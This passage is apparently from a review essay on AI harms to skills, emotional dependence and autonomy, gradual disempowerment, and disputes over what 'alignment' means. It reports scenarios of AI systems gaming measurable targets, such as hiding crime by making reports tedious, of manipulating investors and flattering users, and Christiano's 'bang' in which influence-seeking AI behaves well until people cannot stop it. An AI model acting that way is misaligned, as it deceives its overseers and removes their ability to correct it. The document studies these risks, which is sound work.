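The inexperienced doctors did better while they had the software. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting performance. Six doctors found fewer polyps than before, five found more and two found about the same number.

The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using the software. The experienced Norwegians may also never have relied on it, since it did not help them, and so lost no skill. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez still classed the Polish result as a "signal", meaning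 a finding that rests on one study or on a design open to other explanations.

### Do learners acquire skills in the first place?

Students who rely on AI may never acquire a skill, and the evidence for this is much better. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students. Some practised with an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, some with a version instructed to protect learning, and some without AI. During practice, the ordinary version raised grades by 48% and the protective version by 127%. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The protective version largely avoided this loss, so the harm depends partly on how the assistant helps.

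Newer work suggests that the loss can begin within minutes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had adults solve a series of fraction problems, giving some of the participants GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. In the first experiment, people who had been given the AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the group without it solved 74% and skipped 11%.

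That comparison was flawed because the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and the AI had helped some weak participants solve enough to stay in. In a second experiment with 585 people, they screened everyone with a pretest instead. The gap shrank but was still statistically significant, with the AI group solving 71% of the final problems and the group without AI solving 77%. The difference in skipping was not significant. About 61% of those with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the group without AI. But people chose how to use the AI, so the two kinds of user may have differed in other ways.

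Fifteen minutes is too short a time for anyone to forget how to do fractions. The people without AI had practised more, and those with it may have been annoyed at suddenly having to work without it, especially as wrong answers carried no penalty. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a similar experiment with logic puzzles. Making AI help cheaper led people to ask for it more, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. How much they still reasoned for themselves predicted their later performance better than how often they asked.

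The longest study, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), followed 26,811 Chinese students in grades 7 to 12 over 30 months. After students took up AI, they scored 18% higher on homework and finished it 30% faster, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. Scores fell by 18% in high school entrance exams and 24% in college entrance exams, and the full loss took about two years to appear.

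The students all lived in one county and started using AI at different times, according to the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*. The researchers could therefore compare how a student's scores changed after she started with how scores changed over the same months among students who had not. This method accounts for fixed differences between students, but a teenager who is losing interest in school may turn to AI for that reason, and her falling marks would then look like an effect of the AI. The researchers also relied on students' own reports of when they used AI, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

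Adults learning at work may face the same problem. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers with AI access learned less about an unfamiliar code library. It also cautions that none of these results establishes a lasting loss of skill. The experiments are good evidence that getting answers on demand reduces learning, but much weaker evidence about what happens to someone who mastered a skill years ago.

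### Emotional dependence

Sharma and colleagues found severe emotional attachment to Claude in about 1 conversation in 1,200, and severe reliance, where the user seems unable to function without Claude, in about 1 in 2,500. One user asked whether to shower or eat first. Attached users most often treated Claude as a substitute therapist or a romantic partner. About a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance involved people with no working support from family, friends or professionals. Claude may have displaced that support, or people may have turned to Claude because they had none.

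A trial can help separate these explanations. In 2025 researchers at OpenAI and MIT, including Phang and colleagues, had nearly a thousand people use ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, and these assignments had mixed effects. Those who used the chatbot most each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to talk, so usage was not randomised, and loneliness may have led to the heavy use. Sharma and colleagues mention two other randomised trials of sustained conversation with AI. Neither found a lasting benefit to well-being. This counts against the more hopeful claims, but it doesn't show that AI companionship is harmful.

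Flattery may link deference to an AI with dependence on it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), in experiments with more than 1,600 people. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted that AI more, and were more willing to use it again, than people whose AI did not flatter them. The researchers measured intentions straight after a conversation and did not track how the conflicts ended. Still, people who fall out with friends after following a chatbot's advice have more reason to turn to the chatbot again.

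### The satnav objection

People have always given up skills that tools made unnecessary, and few regret it. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people who had relied more on satellite navigation had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. The loss is probably real, but most drivers would accept it. Sharma and colleagues agree that a sailor who has GPS but can no longer steer by the stars is not disempowered. The fear of such losses is at least as old as Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful.

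Margondai and colleagues answer that AI differs from writing and calculators in three ways. It can take over judgement itself rather than one limited task, companies often design it to keep people using it, and it can learn about its users while they practise less. The point about judgement seems the strongest. The point about design applies to apps that earn money from engagement, but less clearly to an assistant that an employer pays for and wants staff to spend little time on. The researchers concede that the last point does not apply to systems that remember nothing about their users.

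The objection is right that what matters is often how well the person and the tool do together. Suppose that colonoscopy software finds adenomas in 8 more patients per hundred, as a meta-analysis of 44 trials that Zhou cites suggests, and that doctors who get used to it find them in 6 fewer per hundred without it, as in Poland. If clinics use the software in a share f of examinations, patients gain on balance when

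8f > 6(1 − f)

or when f is above about 43%. A clinic that always uses it comes out well ahead. But in a trial at Zhou's own hospital the software brought no improvement, and then any loss of skill would be a pure cost.

This calculation assumes someone will notice when the tool fails. A driver usually finds out that her satnav was wrong when she arrives at the wrong place, but a doctor who misses a growth may not find out for years. A doctor who has lost the skill of spotting growths will also struggle to catch the software's mistakes. Sánchez cites studies in which people read medical images much less accurately when the AI's suggestions were wrong.

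Some skills also have to be ready at once. People relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, as Margondai and colleagues acknowledge, so little may be lost for good. That helps someone who wants to take up mental arithmetic again, but a pilot whose automatic systems have just failed has no time to relearn how to fly manually.

### Endorsement or ability

The man in case 2 is harder to judge than the doctors because his case has no measurable outcome comparable to their missed adenomas. Whether he has lost autonomy depends on what autonomy is, and philosophers disagree about that.

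On some accounts, autonomy depends on whether a person endorses the way he lives. In 1971 Harry Frankfurt distinguished ordinary desires from second-order desires, which correspond to meta-preferences. An addict who hates his craving is not free in this sense, because he acts on it against his own will. By this standard, the man in case 2 is autonomous because he is content to let the assistant write, but a user who resents needing a chatbot to get through the day is not.

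Dependence can produce contentment. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) compares the "happy slaves" whom slave owners in the American South liked to describe with people who happily give up their decisions. He quotes Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. Krook concludes that no reward can make up for lost autonomy.

Douglass's remark shows that the owners were wrong about how enslaved people felt, but it doesn't settle what to say about someone who really is content. Margondai and colleagues describe this harder case, which they call preference inversion. A person becomes so used to the AI that she experiences dependence as her own preference. They predict this state but have not measured it. If it happens, people who are asked whether they endorse their dependence will approve of it more as it deepens.

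Other accounts of autonomy focus on what a person can still do. The philosopher Carina Prunkl, whom Sharma and colleagues cite, separates authenticity, which is pursuing goals that are truly one's own, from agency, which is the capacity to pursue goals and influence the world. On an account that stresses agency, the happy slave lacks autonomy because he cannot leave, however he feels. Such an account also gives a clear objection to a future Krook imagines, in which AI makes better decisions than people do and looks after them as a court-appointed guardian would. Even if everyone liked this arrangement, they might have no power to end it.

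Accounts of this kind have to say whether a person's abilities count with the tool or without it. It is more useful to ask whether the person could reject a bad draft, switch to another assistant or manage without one. If only unaided abilities count, glasses and wheelchairs reduce autonomy, which is absurd. Counting aided abilities in full would make a man who can do nothing without one company's product fully autonomous until the company raises its price and he can no longer afford it. Asking whether people could manage without the tool also helps with preference inversion, because a person's approval of an arrangement means more when they could leave it.

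Sharma and colleagues' definition is closer to the first family of accounts. It concerns whether beliefs, judgements and actions go wrong on a given occasion, and it counts a lost skill only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, sense what matters to them or act on their values. We can therefore learn little about lost abilities from their percentages. Navigating by the stars is clearly not such a skill, but writing to a girlfriend may well be, because people often discover what they feel by trying to put it into words. If the man in case 2 stopped using the assistant for a month and wrote much as he used to, he would have lost little. If he found that he had nothing to say to her, his earlier contentment would be poor evidence that he had been all right.

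## How small harms could add up to a catastrophe

Small harms, such as the lost sleep of 100 million viewers, may together exceed a catastrophic threshold, but that does not make them existential, because the viewers can still work, vote and complain. To do permanent damage, small harms would have to weaken what people rely on to notice and fix problems.

Damage to safeguards can multiply. Suppose a country relies on inspectors, journalists and courts to stop dangerous products, and each misses 1% of cases, independently of the others. All three miss the same case one time in a million. If years of neglect raise each rate to 10%, all three miss it one time in a thousand. A tenfold increase in each safeguard's miss rate makes it a thousand times as likely that all of them fail. Several writers argue that AI could weaken a whole society's safeguards in a similar way.

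### A world run by easy measurements

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) begins by contrasting persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping him work out whether he should. Anyone can learn to persuade by trial and error, because they soon see whether each attempt worked. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide, since it may take years to find out whether Alice's victory brought about the society he wanted. Machine learning makes this difference larger because it can try a huge number of strategies for any goal that can be scored quickly.

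Crime statistics are another of his examples. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a city has 1,000 crimes a year and victims report 60% of them. The police chief wants to cut reports from 600 to 480. Preventing 200 crimes would achieve this, but so would making the forms so tedious that victims report only 48% of crimes. If changing the forms is easier than preventing crimes, an AI system that the city chose for its success in reducing reports will change the forms.

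In Christiano's story, this happens throughout society. Companies pursue profit, eventually by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors try to use their growing wealth to change the world, but their advisers only manipulate them into thinking they have. People notice some of these problems and improve the measures, but eventually the system becomes too complicated to correct without more AI, which they again have to choose by its measurable results. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Most people do get richer for a while, so even experts disagree about whether anything is wrong.

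Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". He also described a "bang", in which AI systems that have learned to seek influence behave well until a war or disaster leaves people unable to stop them. He presented both as failures of intent alignment. The slow version therefore doesn't quite describe AI that does what its operators want, unless the police chief cared only about the number of reports.

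The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubted most steps of the slow version. He argued that a police system that hid its failures from surveys would need to plan about as generally as a person, and that a system that capable could probably learn a vague goal such as preventing crime. He also doubted that competition would force anyone to hand over so much power. The largest technology companies have huge cash reserves, governments regulate banks and hospitals against much smaller dangers, and politicians often neglect even simple measures such as GDP. He expected millions of systems with different simple goals to mostly cancel one another out.

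Christiano replied that he had not meant narrow systems. However well a system understands the world, the people choosing it can judge it only by results they can measure, so they may not be able to select for a vaguer goal. His argument also didn't need competition to become fiercer, because organisations with measurable goals already tend to do better and would come to control more resources. People could gain enormously from AI and still lose influence relative to it. Ngo then stopped fully endorsing his objections because he had partly misread the claim, but his question about why people would let this happen is still a good one.

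In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Christiano conceded that the slow part of the story could last only about a year before AI took control by force. He focused on it because he thought it was the last period when people could change the outcome. He also expected people would probably solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

There is some evidence for the early stage of this account. Feeds that rank by watch time and chatbots that learned to flatter users both show the harm that can follow when a company pursues a convenient number. But people can still correct at least the obvious cases, as OpenAI did when it began withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o within days. Nobody has observed the later stage, in which people can no longer correct such problems.

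### Decisive and accumulative risk

Most earlier writers treated existential risk from AI as decisive, meaning that one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that the risk could also be accumulative, with a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakening society until a shock it would once have survived causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

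Her model comes from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A fault in one place spreads because each failure puts more load on the parts that remain, as when a power station fails and its neighbours have to carry its share. The whole system changes suddenly once it passes some threshold. Society may partly recover between shocks, but it becomes more fragile over time.

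Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, when AI assistants and connected devices run much of daily life. She calls it the "perfect storm MISTER", an acronym for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

The scenario begins with manipulation, as deepfakes and personalised propaganda fill the news and AI assistants keep adjusting their persuasion to each person's responses. Rational public debate becomes nearly impossible, and people can no longer tell a forged message from one a friend wrote. Meanwhile, criminals break into household devices, first to steal identities and later to build networks that attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to design more dangerous pathogens.

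Governments in both democracies and dictatorships expand surveillance, and citizens start to watch what they say even when nobody is listening. By then, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Few new ones have replaced them, because AI systems handle their own maintenance. Each of these problems makes the others harder to solve. For example, a government that nobody believes will struggle to calm a panic about jobs, and the panic gives it a reason for more surveillance. A modest further shock could then bring down one system after another.

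This is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh attaches no probability to it. Some of the harms in it are also large on their own. An engineered pathogen could kill millions of people in an otherwise healthy society, and the loss of 40% of jobs would be an enormous shock. So a reader can find the scenario frightening without accepting that smaller harms could add up to a catastrophe.

The final step, from collapse to irreversible collapse, needs its own argument, because societies can recover from disasters, as Europe did from the Black Death. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people live in many places and circumstances, and that some could adapt even after a global disaster. They add that evidence for one step of such a pathway does not automatically support the rest. For instance, evidence that deepfakes reduce trust would do little to show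 whether a society without trust could rebuild it.

### Gradual disempowerment as a chain

A loss could also become permanent without a collapse. This is the argument behind case 3, in which institutions replace their staff. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes it about the economy, culture and the state. The argument has four linked steps.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that institutions have served people partly because institutions needed them. They think this dependence is a less visible way for people to steer institutions than votes, boycotts and strikes, but a more important one. In their figures, wages and other payments for labour had made up around 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending about 70%. Businesses paid people because they needed their work, and made what people wanted because people had money to spend. States needed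 taxpayers and soldiers, which gave them a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. An ideology needed living followers, so one that ruined them tended to disappear too.

Next, AI removes the need for human workers. A company can copy a capable AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. The company must also give its human staff a minimum wage and safe conditions, and pay taxes on their employment, but it has few such obligations for AI. Countries face the same pressure as the competing firms in case 3, because a country that refuses to switch may fall behind its rivals. The switch speeds up if students and employers think AI will soon do a job, because they stop investing in training for it and fewer people are then available to do it.

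The third link is that pressure in one area weakens the others. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. Attempts to help can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies to pay an income to everyone who has lost a job, it protects people from poverty. But it then depends less on its citizens for money, while they rely on it for income, so it has less to lose by ignoring them.

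Finally, recovery becomes impossible. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, relative disempowerment, and a worse one, absolute disempowerment. In the first, people may be richer than ever and still hold elections, but most economic activity serves purposes they neither chose nor understand. In the second, they can't secure even the basics, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. People who object can't strike, since nobody needs their labour. They can't easily revolt either, because automated police can predict unrest and have no human officers who might refuse an order.

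| Link | Support | Evidence or forecast? |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | States that needed taxes and soldiers had reason to extend schooling and rights; some states that live on oil money answer less to their citizens | Evidence, mostly historical |
| AI removes the need | AI already does some of the work, but studies available in early 2026 found no effect on overall employment | Forecast |
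| Pressure in one area weakens the others | Tobacco companies influenced both laws and public attitudes | Evidence that influence spreads; forecast that AI will make the process reinforce itself |
| Recovery becomes impossible | No precedent | Forecast |

Even the best-supported link has exceptions. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, and many countries spend heavily on pensioners, who supply little labour but vote. Good institutions can apparently outlast the need that helped create them, at least for some decades. A defender of the argument can answer that Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries and army.

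A chain is also less likely than its individual links. Someone who accepts the first link, and gives each of the other three a 50% chance if the ones before it hold, should give the whole chain a 12.5% chance. That would still be a very high probability for an existential catastrophe.

### Could people's own AI protect them?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has objected that people with cheap, faithful AI could use it to protect their own interests. A voter who could never read a 2,000-page bill could ask her AI assistant how it would affect her and who had paid for it. Small shareholders could have AI check what managers were doing with their money. If he is right, the mistake in the gradual scenarios is that institutions become much faster and cleverer while citizens remain as slow and badly informed as before.

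In reply to Christiano, Carl Shulman said he expected people with fairly well-aligned AI to use it at once to make better-aligned AI, and then to largely reverse harms such as manipulation by click-maximising feeds. If people had already lost the power to reverse such harms, he expected them to keep losing control until they had almost none. In his view, a long, comfortable decline is unstable and would soon end in one of these two extremes.

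Kulveit and colleagues agree that this could help, and include AI delegates that speak for individuals among their own remedies, but they doubt that faithful assistants are enough. A worker with an excellent AI negotiator still has little bargaining power if the employer does not need her. Assistants may also truthfully tell her and everyone else that the automated shop is cheaper. Each customer saves money by switching, but together they close the shops that employed them. The customers would have to act together to avoid this, and their assistants could help only if enough people wanted that.

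Savings provide less protection than one might expect. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's argument that England's landed aristocrats started the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. People who rely on owning shares in AI companies face a similar danger if other owners' wealth grows faster and overtakes theirs.

Faithful AI helps people more if they get it while they still have jobs, votes and a free press, because they can then use it to write protections into law. After they lose those things, it can still give them good advice, but they can't change their situation. Greenblatt's objection is therefore a strong reason to doubt that disempowerment is the default in a working democracy, but a much weaker one for a country whose citizens already have little power.

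### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that people in these scenarios are mostly passive, and that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe many feedback loops that make matters worse but none that counteract the harm. Past technologies met organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. Unions in the creative industries have gone on strike over AI, and some protesters have held hunger strikes or tried to corrupt companies' training data. Many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the textile workers were.

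He adds that people act on what they believe is happening. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail and withdraw their money, it fails. Similarly, a belief that AI caused a wave of layoffs could change an election even if bad management was to blame. He also doubts that the process would unfold the same way everywhere, because the European Union has strong employment protections and the Chinese Communist Party controls much of the economy.

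A toy calculation shows how much resistance could matter. Suppose people lose 5% of their remaining influence over institutions each year. After 20 years, they have 36% of their present influence left. If resistance cuts the annual loss to 2%, they have 67% left. The table also includes a case in which resistance fades as people lose influence, reducing the annual loss by 3 percentage points at the start but by only 1.5 once they have half their influence left. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure influence as a single percentage.

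| Resistance | Influence left after 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 8% |
| Steady | 67% | 36% |
| Fading | 59% | 18% |

Steady resistance delays the loss by 30 years in this example, which could be long enough to find a remedy, but it would have to cut the annual loss to zero to prevent it altogether. Fading resistance may be more realistic, because a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers had little lasting success. Industrial workers later won higher wages and the vote in countries whose factories and armies needed them, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that need.

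Jedlička overstates how passive the people in these scenarios are. Christiano's story includes popular movements for reform and states that try to slow down, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss taxes on AI revenue, limits on AI autonomy and stronger democratic processes. But they mostly present these efforts as things that may fail or that somebody ought to try, and they do not work out what would happen if the efforts partly succeeded. Jedlička does not find resistance reassuring, since he thinks the expectation of advanced AI could itself set off serious conflict between people who live off the technology and people who have lost out because of it.

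### What would make the loss permanent

Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic way to regain it. Handing work over to AI is not enough by itself. A ministry that runs entirely on AI has not permanently disempowered anyone if ministers can still overrule the system, replace it, or change the law that put it there.

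On AXRP, Christiano gave two reasons why people might lose these options. They might have no alternative to the AI systems that run things, and the systems might be powerful enough to stop them. By then, most actors in the world would be AI systems whose goals conflicted with the change.

A lack of alternatives is probably the easier obstacle to overcome. People could retrain, although this might take a generation and they would need teachers. Losing control of the police and the army is much harder to recover from, because every other remedy depends on somebody being able to enforce it. A loss in one country need not be permanent while other countries can shelter its exiles or pressure its rulers. If Jedlička is right that countries will follow different paths, a permanent loss is less likely, unless the countries that hand over most power to AI come to dominate the rest.

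Kulveit and colleagues suggest several early signs that researchers could track. In the economy, these include labour's share of GDP, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, researchers could measure how much widely read or watched material people still create. For the state, they could track the complexity of new laws and the use of AI in courts and security forces. None of these signs is conclusive. Labour's share of GDP can also fall because of monopolies or trade, and laws were complex long before AI. Kulveit and colleagues also admit that nobody knows where the critical thresholds lie.

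These are mainly signs of replacement. Sienicki and Sienicki's definition also suggests testing the ability to recover. A government could switch off the AI in one tax office for a week and see whether the staff can still collect taxes. It could also track how often officials overrule AI decisions and whether anything changes when they do. An office that fails such a test can still hire people to regain control. Comparing countries that automate at different speeds would also help address Kulveit and colleagues' worry that researchers lack an outside standard for judging how well institutions serve people.

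### Causes, symptoms or neither

Gradual disempowerment can happen without any harm to attention, values or autonomy. People who concentrate well, hold their own views and do their own writing would still lose influence if no employer or government needed them. These harms are relevant to the argument only if they speed up disempowerment or make it harder to reverse.

Of these harms, lost skills seem the most likely to contribute to a catastrophe, because an institution can't take work back from AI if nobody knows how to do it. Students who get answers on demand learn less, but the evidence that experienced workers lose skills is weaker, so the danger may lie mainly with the next generation of clerks and doctors. Emotional dependence could add to the danger if people defend the systems they rely on. The distorted beliefs and actions that Sharma and colleagues looked for in chats are a separate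 matter, since a person can be misled about her partner without her country losing control of anything.

A change in values could help cause a catastrophe if it left fewer people to object. A society in which everyone had come to prefer AI management would not try to recover, and might not see its position as a loss. The lock-in hypothesis describes one way this could happen, but the evidence for it is early, and eight weeks of hidden persuasion by a chatbot hardly changed people's political views.

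With attention, even the direction of the effect is unclear. Distracted people may be slower to organise, but feeds also spread anger and introduce users to activists, as X's did. Captured attention is also a poor sign of disempowerment. The company behind the feed in case 1 works hard to keep its viewer watching because it earns money from her, whereas companies in an economy with no use for people would have little reason to hold their attention.

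The man in case 2 uses the assistant to write to his girlfriend, who doesn't need an assistant to read his messages. It would be a symptom if he instead needed it to deal with institutions he could no longer understand on his own, much as people need lawyers in court.

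## Whether these harms are alignment problems

In the gradual disempowerment scenario, AI systems can obey their operators at every step while people lose control of their institutions. Some writers would call this a failure of alignment, while others would say that alignment succeeded and the institutions failed. They may agree about everything that happens and still disagree about the word "alignment", because they are comparing the systems' behaviour with the wishes of different people.

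### Aligned with whom?

Christiano's 2018 definition, intent alignment, is the narrowest because it covers only what a system is trying to do. In Christiano's example, an assistant buys apples because it thinks its operator likes them, although the operator prefers oranges. This assistant is aligned but mistaken. Learning more about the operator's tastes would make it more useful without making it more aligned. It could also be wrong about ethics, or fail to foresee that an errand would do damage, and still count as aligned.

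Rohin Shah, first author on Google DeepMind's safety plan, liked this definition because it separates a system's motivation from its competence. He thought that a system trying to help could still make mistakes, but was much less likely to cause human extinction. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Rohin Shah on the State of AGI Safety Research in 2021*, he described alignment failure as an AI competently pursuing a goal its designers did not intend. His example was a calendar assistant that also starts sending emails on its user's behalf.

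Arbital's broad definition of alignment requires good outcomes, so it includes the task of working out which outcomes are good, which Christiano's definition leaves out. Arbital's definition also covers only "sufficiently advanced" AI. A video feed probably doesn't qualify, so people who call a feed misaligned in the broad sense have usually dropped this condition.

Other writers name the people whose values count. Vendrov and Nixon want feeds to be aligned with what users would want if they had more information and more time to think. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) also consider society, and describe engagement-driven feeds as "locally aligned" with their operators but misaligned with the interests of everyone else.

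*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) borrows a framework from economics in which a principal hands a task to an agent, who may not carry it out as the principal would like. An AI system usually has many principals, and LaCroix includes the company that builds it, its users, and others it affects. A system can serve some of them at the expense of the rest, so he thinks it makes little sense to ask whether it is aligned without saying for whom.

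| | Case 1: the video feed | Case 2: the assistant | Case 3: institutions without staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose wishes does the system follow? | The company's | The man's, as he states them | Those of whichever firm or agency runs it |
| Intent alignment: is it trying to do what its operator wants? | Yes, if a ranking model can try to do anything | Yes | Yes, each system is |
| Alignment with users: does it serve what they would want on reflection? | No, she wishes she watched less | Unclear | In part; customers get cheaper and quicker service |
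| Alignment with society: does it serve the people it affects? | No, if many viewers are like her | Mostly, though his girlfriend may object | No, if the argument is right |
| Broad alignment: does running it lead to good outcomes? | Not for viewers like her | Depends on what he has lost | Not once enough institutions have switched |

All three systems pass the narrow test, although the feed's result is doubtful. Christiano acknowledged that it is unclear how to apply a word like "trying" to an AI system. He also warned against inferring a system's motives from its training objective. Evolution selected people for having children, for example, but people don't generally set out to have as many as possible. A model that predicts minutes of viewing may have no motives, and it would then be neither aligned nor misaligned in Christiano's sense.

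In case 3, the answers in the last two rows apply to all the systems together, because each system might serve its own customers or taxpayers very well.

### What the narrow definition leaves out

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, objected to the narrow definition in an online exchange with Christiano. He thought it excluded urgent problems from "alignment" and implied that they mattered less. His main examples were helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation. He also felt that using "alignment" in Christiano's sense meant accepting Christiano's priorities.

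Dai described several ways an AI could corrupt people's values even while trying to do what its operator wanted. It might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development could not keep up. It might invent pleasures that parts of the human mind cannot resist, like stronger versions of video games and social media. If someone asked it for help with a moral question, it might sincerely produce an argument that was persuasive but wrong.

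Christiano agreed that this was a real problem and that nobody should use a definition to settle priorities. He regretted having written that the broad definition includes "less urgent" problems. But he wanted to discuss the problems separately, partly because they require different skills, and he asked for a positive argument that value corruption was as large a risk as Dai believed. He gave such an argument for misaligned AI. He assumed at least a one-in-three chance of superhuman AI within about 20 years and supposed that misalignment would then destroy about a fifth of the future's value, an expected loss of roughly 0.3% a year. He guessed that work on how society's values change would be about ten times less cost-effective.

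Dai thought the two risks were about equal, and put each above 20% if superhuman AI arrived in that time. By his count, about 20 people worked full time on AI motivation and nobody worked on value corruption, though even the tenfold difference in risk that Christiano estimated would justify at least two. Christiano said he would be happy with a ratio of about ten to one. They never agreed on the size of the risk, but both thought some people should be working on value corruption.

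They also found they had been using "wants" differently. Dai had taken it to mean what the operator currently wants, so an AI could be aligned and still help a confused person do something harmful. Christiano meant something closer to what the operator would want after thinking it through, though he could not define it exactly.

This makes case 2 harder to judge. The assistant is plainly trying to do what the man asks. But if he would, on reflection, want to write his own letters to his girlfriend, an assistant aligned in Christiano's sense should be trying to find that out, perhaps by asking once whether he would like help with his own draft instead. If it never considers what he would want on reflection, it may be aligned only with his instructions.

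### Krueger's warning about the word

David Krueger (2026), who co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment, calls "alignment" a dangerous word in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*. He recalls that researchers first used it for the hard technical problem of building an AI that people could safely trust with a task because it would not act against them. Its use changed with large language models. GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, could translate the word for apple only if the user typed out a list of translated fruit for it to continue. After alignment techniques turned such models into products that follow instructions, many researchers began to use the word for getting a model to do what people want, which is different from getting it to want to do so.

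Krueger argues that the resulting confusions all make the situation look better than it is. When developers call a model aligned, they may mean only that it seems so to them, since nobody has a reliable way to check a model's goals. They may also mean that it follows instructions well, which is a much lower standard than having values good enough that it could be left in charge. Even a complete technical solution would not settle whose intentions the AI serves, and it might serve a company that cares only about profit.

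The narrow usage is now common in assessments of progress. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that as models have become more capable, they have also become "more aligned" on several measures, including compliance with their specification, the document in which a developer sets out how a model should behave. The post adds that this progress has not kept up with the rising stakes. A delivery firm could still replace its planners with a model that complies perfectly with its specification.

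Dai's and Krueger's complaints require different changes. Dai wanted a word that kept attention on the neglected problems. Krueger's complaint is compatible with the narrow definition, as long as nobody uses "aligned" to mean "safe".

### The dispute over recommender systems

In the most detailed argument about whether a present-day harm belongs with alignment, Vendrov and Nixon argued in 2019 that work on feeds would help researchers align far more capable AI, because both kinds of system have to learn what people value from limited feedback and withstand manipulation. Feeds already face constant attacks from intelligence agencies and from companies trying to raise their pages' rankings. Billions of people use feeds, so researchers would quickly find out which methods worked.

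One of their suggestions would help the viewer in case 1. Once a month, the app would show her how she had divided her time between, say, politics, sport and entertainment, and let her set the division she preferred. It would then adjust her feed toward that division.

They also estimated the direct cost of badly aligned feeds. They took the time people spent on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix to be about 2.4 billion hours a day. Dividing by 24 gives 100 million people watching at any moment, or 100 million person-years every year. They then assumed that a better feed would improve this time by 1%:

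100 million person-years × 1% = 1 million healthy life-years a year

They assumed the 1% figure, which they considered conservative, and could easily imagine the total being a hundred times larger or smaller. They also used an existing estimate that risks from advanced AI account for the loss of 3 billion healthy life-years a year, and guessed that solving the feed problem would reduce those risks by 0.01% to 0.1%. This indirect benefit would be 300,000 to 3 million life-years a year, about as much as the direct benefit, although their own scoring ranked the indirect benefit higher. Vendrov wrote that he had very low confidence that the numbers meant anything.

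The first of Shah's three objections concerned the evidence of harm. The essay had supported its list of harms with four links. Two were to news articles, and a third was to a study of what users believed about Facebook's algorithm. The last was about phones reducing people's mental capacity, an effect that might have come from email rather than feeds. Shah was not convinced either way about whether feeds caused a major problem.

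He also argued that changing a feed without a specific problem to fix could easily make it worse. If a company trains its feed on people's considered judgements but can afford to collect only a few thousand, the model might wrongly learn to recommend posts encouraging suicide. Or the judgements might be accurate but so moralistic that the feed removes too much harmless fun and people stop using it. If people could instead tell the feed what they wanted in plain language, they might ask for examples of how terrible the other political party is.

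His last objection was that alignment concerns AI systems that act deliberately and plan in new situations. Feeds do not do this, so he expected little of the work on them to carry over. He thought someone who mainly cared about advanced AI should work on that directly.

Vendrov accepted the first objection. In October 2021 Vendrov and Nixon added a note to the essay calling the evidence for concrete harms "quite weak and speculative", but said their main argument did not depend on it. Vendrov still thought some changes, such as ranking by users' considered judgement, would probably do good even if feeds were not causing a problem. He saw the last objection as the real point of disagreement, and replied that some feeds used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards its actions bring, and that such feeds could carry out new and complex sequences of actions. Shah doubted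 this because he thought most such systems repeated what had worked before, with possible exceptions among the largest game-playing ones, though he agreed that good changes were possible and that some of the same skills were useful for both kinds of work.

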